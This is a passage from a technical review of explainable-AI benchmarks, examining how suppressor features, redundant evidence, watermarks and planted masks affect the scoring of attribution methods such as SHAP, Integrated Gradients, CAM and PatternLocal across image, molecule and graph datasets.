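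Defenders of this view do not appear to have published a reply to the argument of Haufe and colleagues, but Haufe's own group concedes much of the view. Wilming and colleagues (2021) define one set of features that influence the model and another of features associated with the label. For this example, they list both features in the first set and only x1 in the second. In their paper on *GECOBench*, a benchmark for text classifiers, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write that correctness with respect to the data is only one goal of interpreting models. Haufe and colleagues themselves describe a developer who wants to know every feature the model uses in order to delete the rest. A method with the statistical association property could lead this developer to delete x2 and ruin the model, so the property can't be necessary for that purpose.

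Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "changing x2". One is turning up the machine, which raises both readings equally and leaves x1 − x2 unchanged. The other is overwriting the second microphone's reading in the computer, which changes the output. Haufe and colleagues mean the first when they say, of a similar example, that the model is invariant to changes in the suppressor, while Janzing and colleagues mean the second when they define interventional removal. Both are right, but "uses x2" ordinarily describes the program, so in that sense this model uses x2.

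### Shortcuts, biomarkers and single outputs

Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but may stop doing so elsewhere. A suppressor is not a shortcut in this sense, and *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attributing importance to a watermark that acts only as a suppressor is not evidence of shortcut learning. Relying on a suppressor can still be a weakness. If someone moves the second microphone to a different machine, the error of x1 − x2 rises from 0 to 2, twice the error of always predicting 0. A score of zero for x2 would hide this dependence. It is better to find the feature with a faithful attribution method and then check whether it predicts the label. The check needs only the data, so the attribution method doesn't have to include it.

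The statistical association property is the right requirement in a search for biomarkers, since a suppressor would be a false lead. It isn't sufficient, because a feature can be associated with a disease without causing it. But a clinic that only wants to choose which measurements to take for a diagnosis has to keep the suppressor, because the diagnosis gets worse without it.

The model returns 1 for the earlier input (0, −1), in which x1 is exactly average. If x2 had been average too, the output would have been 0, so an explanation that leaves out x2 can't account for this output. The methods that did best in the 2021 experiment are poorly suited to explaining single outputs. Wilming and colleagues report that for a single image, the maps from the two best neural-network methods closely matched the maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image.

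### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended these experiments to nonlinear models. Their images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. There are 40,000 images for each of four tasks:

- LIN: a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- MULT: the same shapes and positions, but multiplied with the background.
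- RIGID: a T or an L at a random position and rotation.
- XOR: both shapes in every image, each either added or subtracted. The class depends on whether their signs match.

The background is white noise with independent pixels, smoothed noise with correlated nearby pixels, or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside a shape indicates what the background looks like underneath it. The mask contains only the pixels of the shapes and, in LIN and MULT, the pixels where the absent shape would have been.

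For each task and background, Clark and colleagues chose a signal strength at which their models averaged at least 80 per cent test accuracy. The table gives the signal's weight in the image, followed by the accuracy of a convolutional network.

| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.03; 90.1% | 0.02; 99.9% | 0.1; 93.9% |
| MULT | 0.64; 100.0% | 0.04; 98.5% | 0.3; 91.3% |
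| RIGID | 0.575; 100.0% | 0.375; 100.0% | 0.6; 99.9% |
| XOR | 0.1; 100.0% | 0.1; 100.0% | 0.2; 100.0% |

In three of the four tasks, the network worked with a weaker signal on smoothed noise than on white noise, and in LIN it was also more accurate, as expected if it used neighbouring pixels to cancel the background. Even if the improvement came only from sharp shapes standing out more against a smooth background, the network would still have to compare pixels on both sides of an edge to detect it. The evidence is indirect, because Clark and colleagues did not alter the background pixels to measure how much the network relied on them.

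The study tested sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model: a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One measure was the share of the attribution score inside the mask. Another, based on the earth mover's distance, was how far the score would have to move to match the mask. In most cases the methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise, most clearly in RIGID. No method was best in every case, and models with similar accuracy could get very different attribution maps. A Laplace filter, which detects edges in the image and does not use the model, beat nearly all the methods in RIGID and XOR on smoothed noise.

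Clark and colleagues attribute the drop on smoothed noise to the methods' difficulty in telling suppressors from informative pixels. But if the networks did use the background, some of the attribution counted as error was accurate. Clark and colleagues consider a model that uses only part of the mask equally correct, so their measures penalize omissions only lightly, but they make no allowance for a model that needs pixels outside the mask. The Laplace filter's success also shows that a method can score highly without any information about the model.

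The statistical association property also has a problem in the XOR task. Each shape is added half of the time and subtracted half of the time in both classes, so each pixel in the mask is, on its own, independent of the label. If the property is read literally, these pixels should get no credit, yet they are exactly the ones the benchmark counts as correct. Clark and colleagues say that this mask agrees with the earlier definition based on association, which is true only if pixels are considered jointly. Elsewhere they also accept features linked to the label "by construction", which covers these pixels. But considering pixels jointly would also allow credit for suppressors, since x1 and x2 together predict s better than x1 does alone.

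### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Pattern to nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear model of the network around one input, such as LIME's. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and regresses each feature on the linear model's output. The regression coefficients are the scores. A feature whose effect the model has cancelled should no longer vary with the output, so it should get a score near zero.

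In one example, the label depends on whether two signals, s1 and s2, have the same sign, and the features are s1 + d, s2 − d and d. The slope of the best decision function with respect to the suppressor d is proportional to s1 − s2, so gradients and LIME assign importance to d almost everywhere. In a simulation with 2,500 points, PatternLocal assigned d almost none.

The derivation behind this result uses the covariances of the whole population, and it fails for some local weightings that depend only on distance, although it is presented as holding for all of them. For x1 − x2, weighting the examples by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 around the input gives x1 a covariance of 0.4 with the output and x2 a covariance of −0.2, so the suppressor gets a third of the total. As the neighbourhood shrinks, PatternLocal removes less of the suppressor's contribution, and the suppressor's share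 approaches a half, the same as with the raw weights.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in XOR and RIGID, although in RIGID with smoothed noise the edge filters did as well or better. It also did well on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edge filters failed in the examples shown because the lesions lack sharp edges. However, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method to minimise the distance from the mask on a validation set. The comparison therefore shows how well each method can match the mask when masks are available for tuning, which they are not for real data.

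Gjølbye and colleagues say that PatternLocal remains faithful to the model because it regresses on the model's approximate output, not the label. The scores do depend on the model, but they don't measure reliance. Without local weighting, x1 and x2 score 1 and 0 for the model x1 − x2, and 1 and 1/2 for a worse model that returns x1 and ignores x2. Of these two models, the suppressor x2 therefore has a nonzero score only for the one that ignores it. The scores correctly describe whether the output rises and falls with the hum, which would be useful to an auditor. However, the method can violate the statistical association property when the model is imperfect, since x2 can have a nonzero score while being independent of the label.

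### Whitening the data

Suppression depends on correlation between features, so one could remove the correlation before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five such transformations on 8-by-8-pixel XAI-TRIS images with smoothed noise. They trained new models on the transformed images and applied sixteen attribution methods. Averaged over methods and tasks, the three best transformations raised the scores almost to the level for white noise, but the gains varied considerably between methods and models.

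Clark and colleagues' mathematical analysis of two features ranked the transformations in nearly the opposite order. In that analysis, only partial regression, which replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from the others, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. On the images, partial regression was one of the two least effective transformations. They explain that with many features, each remainder mixes several other features and can still carry unwanted noise.

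Partial regression works in the microphone example. Predicting x1 from x2 and subtracting the prediction leaves x1 − x2, which is s. A new model needs only this feature, so an attribution for that model is right to give it all the credit. But the system as a whole still needs both microphones, because the preprocessing now does the subtraction, and labelling the new feature "x1" hides this. The procedure also requires retraining, so it can't explain a model that is already in use.

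### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley", keeps the Shapley formula but changes what each feature adds. When feature j joins a set S, its contribution is

E[ Y | x_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

where Y is the label. The features in S are set by intervention, while x_j is only observed. Setting x1 by hand cuts it off from the voice and the hum, so it no longer links them, and x2 adds nothing. If x2 is the hum itself, and so a cause of x1, then x1 keeps its conditional credit of 3x1/4 − x2/2 and x2 gets 0. The credits no longer add up to the output. For the input (0, −1), x1 gets 1/2 and the other half of the output goes to nobody.

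In the breakfast example, cc-Shapley gives carbohydrates no credit for diabetes. In another simulation, with glucose, average blood sugar and body-mass index, ordinary Shapley values make a high body-mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reverses the sign. On real measurements of eight proteins, it also brings the credit for two proteins closer to their individual associations with the target protein.

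Martin and Haufe accept that individual associations aren't enough, because some features matter only in combination with others. When the label is the XOR of two coin flips, cc-Shapley credits both coins, although neither predicts the label alone. It guarantees zero credit only for a feature that the causal graph separates from the label. This condition is more sensible than the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues state it.

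The method needs that causal graph, which researchers seldom have, and it must estimate two expectations for every feature and every set. It is also unsuitable for images, where the same pixel can show different things in different examples. Most importantly for benchmarks, the formula contains the label but no trained model, so the models x1 − x2 and x1/2 would get the same cc-Shapley values, although only x1 − x2 uses the second microphone.

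## How a faithful attribution can score badly

Redundant features and suppressors can both make an accurate model depend on features outside the mask. The copied-feature example shows how much this can lower the score of a faithful attribution.

### Scoring the copied feature

In that example, the mask contains only x1, but the trained model returns x2, a copy of x1, so a faithful attribution is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

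The highest-scoring feature is x2, which is outside the mask, so precision and recall are both 0. The AUROC compares x1 with each of the other four features, counting a tie as half a win. Because x1 scores lower than x2 and ties with the three noise features, the AUROC is (0 + ½ + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.375. Random scores would average 0.5, so a correct description of the model gets a lower AUROC than random guessing would on average.

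| Attribution | AUROC against the mask (x1) | AUROC against what the model uses (x2) |
|---|---|---|
| all credit to x2 | 0.375 | 1 |
| equal credit to x1 and x2 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| all credit to x1 | 1 | 0.375 |

Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the copies, whichever one the model uses, so it gets 0.875. An attribution that credits x1 gets the perfect score, even though this model ignores x1. A method could produce that attribution without running the model, for example by picking the table's first column that predicts the label.

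### Separating the method's errors from the model's

A score of 0.375 shows only a mismatch between the attribution and the mask. The method may have described the model wrongly, the model may have learned a rule other than the benchmark's, or both. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so one has to change the input and see whether the output responds as the attribution or the mask implies.

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on models that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. They invented 16 binding rules, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine" (both are groups of atoms), and labelled molecules from a public database by each rule. To limit accidental correlations, they included equal numbers of molecules for every combination of present and absent groups.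 They trained two kinds of graph network on each rule and used AUROC to measure how well the Integrated Gradients scores picked out the atoms in the rule.

The networks predicted the labels almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but one case. The attributions scored between 0.97 and 1 for rules with a single group, but often much lower for longer rules. On "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the attributions for the two networks scored 0.7 and 0.6, although the networks' predictions scored 0.995 and 0.99.

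To find out whether the low scores came from the attribution method or the networks, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules in which the method had attributed the prediction to atoms outside the rule. One network gave a molecule that satisfied the three-group rule a 0.97 probability of binding, but part of the attribution fell on ring atoms that were irrelevant to the rule. They changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability dropped to 0.20. They found at least one such alteration for every rule without a high attribution score, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules.

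The study's most extreme case used a hypothetical rule for the protein ADRB2, which required a molecule to contain a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen. The network's AUROC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but the attribution AUROC was 0.11. The attribution consistently highlighted only the nitrogen group. If the nitrogen ranks first and the rule's other eight atoms rank below every atom outside the rule, the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11. When the researchers altered a molecule so that it broke the rule, the predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995. The study's lowest attribution score therefore came from attributions that had exposed a real fault in the network.

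These tests are good evidence that the networks used other rules, but weaker evidence that the attributions were right in detail. The researchers chose the alterations by hand, using the attributions as a guide, and they report no comparison with alterations chosen without that guide. Adding or changing an atom also affects several of a molecule's properties at once. The researchers say that their score does not measure whether an attribution is correct, since an attribution should be faithful to the model and not to an analyst's expectations.

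Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, found the same pattern in simpler models that represent a molecule by the fragments it contains. In one of their datasets, a molecule counted as active if it contained a benzene, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group. The attributions also picked out ethers, which are not in the rule but often occur with benzenes and alkynes in the database. When the researchers added inactive molecules that contained some but not all of the three required fragments, the attribution scores rose. Since they had not changed the attribution method, at least part of the earlier shortfall must have come from what the models had learned.

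Sundar and Colwell also argue that if two accurate models get different attributions for the same molecule, at least one must be wrong. That is true if "wrong" means that a model departs from the binding rule, but both attributions can still describe their own models correctly.

### Graph networks that can use node degree

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, scored the same attributions against two different keys. Their networks classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Each graph has a random base, to which the generator usually attaches a small pattern called a motif. They used four datasets:

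- BA2Motif: class 1 has a "house" (a square with a triangular roof), and class 0 has a ring of five nodes.
- BA2grid: class 1 has a three-by-three grid, and class 0 has only the base.
- GridHouse: class 1 has both a grid and a house, and class 0 has only one of them.
- HouseColors: class 1 has at least one green house, and class 0 at least one blue house.

They trained three architectures. GIN and GC are convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes through a stack of trained layers. GESN is a recursive network that repeats one untrained step many times and trains only the final readout. The best network of each architecture classified every training, validation and test graph correctly.

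CAM, which splits the output into a contribution from each node, nevertheless scored only 0.769 for GESN on BA2Motif when the key was the planted motif. A node's degree is its number of edges, and a graph's average degree is a simpler rule that also separates the classes perfectly. The house has six edges and the ring has five, so a 25-node graph has an average degree of 2 × 26/25 = 2.08 with a house and 2 × 25/25 = 2 with a ring. The same rule separates the classes perfectly in BA2grid and GridHouse. Fontanesi and colleagues therefore built a second key that marks the nodes with a high degree. The table lists the AUROC against the motif first and the AUROC against the degree key second.

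| Dataset and method | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif, CAM | 0.769 → 1.0 | 0.911 → 0.812 | 0.843 → 0.965 |
| BA2Motif, Integrated Gradients | 0.776 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.412 | 0.893 → 0.958 |
| BA2grid, CAM | 0.806 → 1.0 | 0.954 → 0.822 | 1.0 → 0.731 |
| BA2grid, Integrated Gradients | 0.808 → 1.0 | 0.863 → 1.0 | 0.904 → 0.952 |
| GridHouse, CAM | 0.696 → 1.0 | 0.903 → 0.847 | 0.953 → 0.9 |
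| GridHouse, Integrated Gradients | 0.777 → 0.987 | 0.834 → 1.0 | 0.823 → 1.0 |
| HouseColors, CAM | 0.994 | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| HouseColors, Integrated Gradients | 0.963 | 0.994 | 0.947 |

For GESN, every score against the degree key is 1.0 or close to it. HouseColors is a control because its average degrees run from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes, so degree can't identify the class. Both methods scored at least 0.947 against the planted houses in HouseColors for all three networks. The methods can evidently score well on GESN when the degree rule isn't available, which suggests the lower scores elsewhere came from the network. The control isn't perfect, since HouseColors is the only dataset whose nodes carry useful features of their own.

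For the convolutional networks, CAM fits the motif better than the degree key in five of six cases, while Integrated Gradients fits the degree key better in five of six. The two methods agree only on BA2Motif, where both fit the motif better for GIN and the degree key better for GC. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the convolutional networks rely more on the motif, and they suspect that Integrated Gradients favours high-degree nodes when the input features are constant. If so, its perfect scores for GESN are also weak evidence, and the case for the degree rule rests mostly on CAM.

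That case is partly circular, because the researchers arrived at the degree rule partly by studying the attributions and then used the attributions to confirm that GESN follows it. The average degrees show that the rule would work, but not that the network uses it. A direct test, which the researchers did not report, would be to add one edge to the random base of a BA2Motif graph with a ring. This would raise the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house, so the network's answer should change if it uses the average degree but not if it detects houses. The degree key also only approximates the rule, since low-degree nodes affect the average too.

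*Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, contains stronger evidence, although they don't present it this way. They varied the number of layers and kept the networks that exceeded 90 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. If all nodes start with the same features, one GIN layer gives each node a value that depends only on its number of neighbours. The output of a one-layer GIN can therefore depend only on how many nodes there are of each degree, so it cannot detect a house. On BA2Motif, CAM's average score for the one-layer GINs was 0.78 against the motif and 1.00 against the degree key. Because the architecture prevents these networks from detecting the motif, the lower score is not evidence that CAM misreported them.

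With five layers the order reversed, to 0.96 for the motif key and 0.61 for the degree key. PNA, an architecture that receives degree information directly, matched the degree key better at every depth. Among two-layer GINs trained on BA2Motif, networks that ended training with small weights matched the degree key better, and those with large weights matched the motif key better. A benchmark could therefore need a different answer key for each trained network, even with the same data and architecture.

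### Redundant evidence and sufficient parts

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer had warned about such problems in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). The pitfalls they list include redundant evidence and trivial explanations, as well as weak models and default classes. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes evidence as redundant when several explanations are valid, so comparing a method's output with only one of them can make the method look weak. A trivial explanation is one that a simple baseline can find without analysing the network. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* mentions benchmarks in which picking random nodes or edges recovers the planted answer.

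The mask can also contain redundant evidence. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found this in a popular benchmark called BA-Shapes. Its generator attaches 80 houses to a base of 300 nodes, and the network classifies each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside one. The mask is the whole house. They ran a trained network on separate pieces of the graph around left-shoulder nodes. The house alone gave the correct class in nearly all cases, but so did the triangle at its top alone and the square at its bottom alone.

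Suppose an attribution divides all its credit equally among the three edges of the triangle. The house has six edges, so selecting only the edges with credit gives a recall of at most ½. Half of the mask's edges score higher than every edge outside it and the other half tie with the outside edges, so the AUROC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A perfect attribution for a network that uses only the triangle would therefore fall a quarter short of the maximum AUROC.

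Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the smallest motif that gives the right prediction and using it as the key. In some cases this key would fit the network better than the house does, but a part that is sufficient for the prediction is not necessarily the part the network uses. The square was about as good as the triangle, so the network may use both when it has the full graph. The cut-out pieces are also unlike the graph the network was trained on.

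### High scores for unfaithful attributions

The BA-Shapes results also suggest the opposite error, in which an unfaithful attribution scores well. GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, had an AUROC of 0.98 for the nodes at the top of a house. But when Himmelhuber and colleagues ran the network on only the six highest-scoring edges of each explanation, the predicted class changed for 66 per cent of these nodes. Some of the changes may have occurred because the reduced graph was an unusual input, but a small part of the graph that the network classifies differently explains the original prediction poorly.

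The AUROC can be high despite such faults when the mask is small. If the mask contains six edges and 300 lie outside it, a method can rank six wrong edges above the whole mask and still score 1 − 6/300 = 0.98, even though none of its top six edges are right. The area under the precision–recall curve, which does not count the many edges correctly left out, was only 0.69 for the same nodes.

A method can also score well because the planted feature is easy to see. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe tested this possibility in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a translucent watermark near the top of some images and created three settings:

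- Linked: 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats have the watermark.
- Balanced: half of the dogs and half of the cats have it.
- None: no image has it.

They trained convolutional networks in each setting and tested them in all three. The table gives the networks' average AUROC for telling cats from dogs, multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | Tested on linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on none |
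|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The AUROC of the networks trained on linked watermarks fell from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. Attributions for these networks should look different from those for the other networks.

The researchers applied five attribution methods to each test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whether the network had trained on linked or balanced watermarks. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio (R²), depending on the method, while the training setting explained only 2 or 3 per cent. Even an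 edge-detection filter gave higher values when the watermark was present.

If a benchmark had included only the linked networks and tested whether attributions highlighted this watermark, all five methods would have appeared to detect the shortcut. Only the other two settings show that the same methods also highlight the watermark when there is no shortcut to detect.

A further experiment linked the class to the lightness of the whole image. Breaking that link reduced the networks' AUROC from 96.8 to 64.3. In all three training settings, the importance that four of the five methods assigned to lightness still rose and fell with the brightness of the test image.

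### Attribution to an unfamiliar watermark

Some of this attribution may have been correct. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 89.8 on clean images, 87.1 when half of the images had a watermark and 84.7 when the watermark was mostly on dogs. The photographs were otherwise the same, so the watermark must have changed some of the outputs. A faithful attribution for those networks has to assign the watermark some importance, even though they could not have learned it as a shortcut.

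These networks' attributions also assigned the most importance to the watermark. With these networks included, the training setting explained between 8 and 31 per cent of the variation. The 3 per cent figure applies only to the linked and balanced networks, so it does not show that the attributions hardly depended on the network.

The comparison between linked and balanced networks is also hard to interpret because a network trained on balanced watermarks may use the marked pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. The watermark is then a suppressor, and adding it to a photograph would change the output very little, as the nearly constant AUROC of the balanced networks suggests. But overwriting the marked pixels with black could still change the output considerably. Attributions to the watermark could therefore be faithful for both kinds of network, even though it is a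 shortcut only for the linked ones.

A better test of faithfulness would measure how much each network's output changes when the watermark is added to or removed from a photograph, and compare that change with the attribution. The researchers had made the image pairs this test needs, but they compared the attributions with the training setting instead.

They also repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that 0 stood for the brightest value instead of the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP) and one other method, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the linked and balanced networks. By default, it measures changes from an input of zeros, which had been a black image and was now a white one. A pale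 watermark differs a lot from black and only a little from white, so the formula alone makes such a reversal more likely. Each calculation may be correct for its own baseline, but someone looking for shortcuts would get opposite impressions from two ways of storing the same picture.

The study is therefore convincing evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove that a network has learned a shortcut. Its stronger conclusion, that the attributions are largely independent of the model, goes beyond what the experiment measured.

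### Changes in the ranking of methods

In the graph experiments, these errors affect some methods' scores more than others, so a benchmark may not identify the best method. For the two convolutional networks, the ranking of CAM and Integrated Gradients reverses in all six comparisons when the key changes from motif to degree. For GIN on BA2grid, CAM scores 0.954 and Integrated Gradients 0.863 under the motif key, but CAM scores 0.822 and Integrated Gradients 1.0 under the degree key.

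The motif key also determined which methods remained in the comparison. Fontanesi and colleagues dropped GNNExplainer as unreliable because most of its scores against the motif were closer to those of random attributions than to those of the other methods. They did not report its scores against the degree key. One of its low scores was 0.367 for GESN on BA2Motif, where they later concluded that the network was not using the motif. That score is therefore poor evidence that GNNExplainer is unreliable, although it may well be.

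Repeating the training doesn't solve the problem. In the copied-feature example, suppose half of the training runs produce the model x1 and half produce x2. Interventional SHAP describes each model correctly and scores 1 in the first half and 0.375 in the second, an average of 0.69. Conditional SHAP gives the same attribution in every run and scores 0.875. More runs would only make conditional SHAP's higher average score look more certain.

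Other methods that credit both copies have the same advantage. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature by how consistently it moves in the same direction as the model's output. The score is ½(1 + N/D), where N is the sum over examples of the centred feature times the centred output, and D is the sum of the absolute values of those products. For the model x2, both copies score 1 and the noise features score about ½, so the AUROC against the mask is again 0.875. The score correctly shows that x1 moves with the output, but it can't show that the model ignores x1.

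Visible planted features can distort a ranking too, by favouring methods that behave like the edge filters that did well on XAI-TRIS.

Rankings do not always change. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared methods on BA-Shapes and two other datasets, using both the planted answer and a measure of whether each explanation was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two sets of results had a strong positive correlation. In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, SubgraphX came first on average both for matching the planted answer and for faithfulness, but a different method came second on each. When the network does rely on the planted features, the two kinds of ground truth should largely agree, but a reader can't tell whether it does from scores against the planted answer alone.

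One partial check is to score the planted mask like any other attribution. *GInX-Eval* (2023) evaluates the mask alongside seven attribution methods, random scores and the mask's inverse. If a method beats the mask on a sound test of the network's behaviour, the mask is probably not the best description of that network.

Researchers still score attributions against the generating function, as in Katakam's 2026 comparison of five methods. *Feature salience* itself cites benchmarks from 2022 to 2025 as experimental proof that attribution methods give importance to features outside the ground truth. The methods do this, but knowing which features were planted can't by itself establish that the networks weren't using the others. Clark and colleagues ask for new benchmarks in which the planted features blend into the background. This would remove the edge filters' advantage, but a network could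 still learn to use something outside the mask.

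## Benchmark designs that fix what the model uses

An attribution outside the mask counts against the attribution method only if the model relies on the features inside the mask. Some benchmark designers have tried to guarantee this by restricting the data, testing the model after training, or setting its weights by hand. Others use no mask and measure how the model responds when features are removed.

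### Weakening every other feature

A benchmark that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020 shows dogs and birds on backgrounds that correlate perfectly with their class, and it counts only the background as ground truth. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the background alone, the animal alone, and both together, so excluding the animal from the ground truth was unjustified.

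Their remedy is to weaken the link between the labels and everything already in the images. In a two-class dataset, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then alter each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model that does not use the watermark can at best predict the original label, which matches the new one with probability r. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

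With r = 0.8 the limit is 80 per cent, so a model with an expected accuracy of 90 per cent must use the watermark. With r = 0.5 the new labels are coin flips and the limit is 50 per cent. On a finite test set, a model can exceed the limit by luck. At r = 0.8, a model that ignores the watermark can have about a 4 per cent chance of getting 170 or more of 200 test images right, so 85 per cent accuracy on 200 images is weak evidence that a model uses the watermark. With 2,000 images, the chance of reaching 85 per cent is less than one in a hundred million.

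The same reasoning limits the share of images to which the model would assign the same class with or without the watermark. Its expected accuracy is at most the limit p on these images and at most 1 on the rest. If its overall accuracy is A, these images make up at most (1 − A)/(1 − p) of the total. The bound is a half for A = 0.9 and p = 0.8, and a tenth for A = 0.95 and p = 0.5.

But even at 100 per cent accuracy, the bound doesn't show that the watermark is the only feature the model uses. Suppose the original task was to tell two species of bird apart, and r = 0.8. In the model, a watermark adds 3 to the log odds of the positive class and its absence subtracts 3, while the species adds or subtracts 1. The watermark always determines the predicted class, so the model is never wrong. Yet the probability it gives a watermarked image is 0.98 for one species and 0.88 for the other. Most attribution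 methods explain this probability, so a faithful one must attribute some of it to the bird. Setting r to 0.5 removes the network's main reason to learn such a dependence, although memorising the training images could still produce one.

Suppressors are another gap. One alteration that Zhou and colleagues use changes the brightness of part of the image. The rest of the photograph indicates how bright that part should be, so it can help the network detect the change even though it doesn't predict the new label by itself. The network may therefore rely on pixels outside the altered region.

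Their mask correctly includes every region that any of the alterations could have changed, even those left unaltered in a given image. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top.

In their main image experiment, they trained 100 networks, each on a pair of similar bird species with r = 0.5 and one type of alteration, and 70 per cent exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They expected nearly all of the attribution for these networks to fall inside the mask, but none of the five methods consistently achieved this. SHAP did best. When the masks covered 40 per cent of the image, an average of 69 per cent of its attribution fell inside them, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. Some of the other 31 per cent could reflect real use of the surroundings, but the networks' accuracy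 can't show how much.

### Training a rule and then testing for it

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, test the trained network directly. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of small black images with up to three white objects: a letter, a 10-by-10-pixel box and a 4-by-4-pixel box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or "buckets". To induce the rule "both boxes are present", for example, they assign label 1 to the three buckets that contain both boxes and label 0 to the other nine.

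After training a network on all the buckets, they measure its accuracy on new images from each bucket separately. They can also generate images that differ in one object and check whether the predicted class changes. If the network follows the both-boxes rule, swapping A for B does not change the class, and deleting either box from an image with both changes the class from 1 to 0. For this rule, the training data contain every combination of objects, so no object can serve as a proxy for another. In the copied-feature example, the equivalent would be to add labeled inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the training data.

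Some rules don't label every bucket. The rule "A means 0 and B means 1" doesn't cover the four buckets that have no letter, so Kim and colleagues leave them out. A network could then detect only B and return 0 by default, as in one of the pitfalls for graph networks. Running it on images without a letter would show whether it does this.

The ground-truth mask also marks only whole objects, but a network can tell the large box from the small one by its outline, which is 36 of its 100 pixels. Kim and colleagues score attributions by intersection over union, the area shared by the attribution and the mask divided by the total area they cover, and count a score above 0.5 as correct. An attribution of exactly the outline would score 0.36. In their tests of ten methods, most did reasonably well on average when the rule involved one object, and none reached 0.5 on rules that involved several. The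 simple and complex rules use the same objects, so outlines are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Comparing pairs of inputs or models

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, train a backdoor into a network. They add a trigger pattern to some training images and relabel them, so that the network learns to assign a chosen class to any image with the trigger. Each test image has a version with the trigger and a version without it. The two are otherwise identical, so any difference between the network's outputs must come from the trigger's pixels. To score an attribution, Yang and colleagues replace its highest-scoring pixels with those of the clean image and measure how far the prediction returns to normal. The trigger is guaranteed to be the correct answer only for attributions that compare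 these two versions. An attribution that compares the image with a black one explains a different change in output, and may correctly credit pixels outside the trigger.

Yang and Kim make claims only about relative importance. Their benchmark, BAM, pastes ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene in every combination, and they train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, about chance level, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. The object therefore matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and a good attribution method should give its pixels a higher score in the object network.

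If the benchmark only required low scores on objects in the scene network, a method could do perfectly by returning zero everywhere. Comparing the two networks prevents this. But a method can put the networks in the right order and still describe both badly. If the object determines all of one network's output and none of the other's, scores of 0.3 and 0.2 are in the right order, but the first is too low and the second is too high.

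For finer comparisons, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. The first network's training data had a dog in every image of one scene class, the second's in two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog is less useful for identifying the scene when more classes have one, so they expected the networks to rely on it less. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always ignore the dog and use the background, which identifies the scene perfectly. Yang and Kim's measurements largely answer this objection for the one class they tested, bamboo forest. When up to six classes had a dog, removing it lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points, so those networks did use it. With seven or more, accuracy changed by at most two points. These results are enough to distinguish the two groups of networks, but not to rank all ten.

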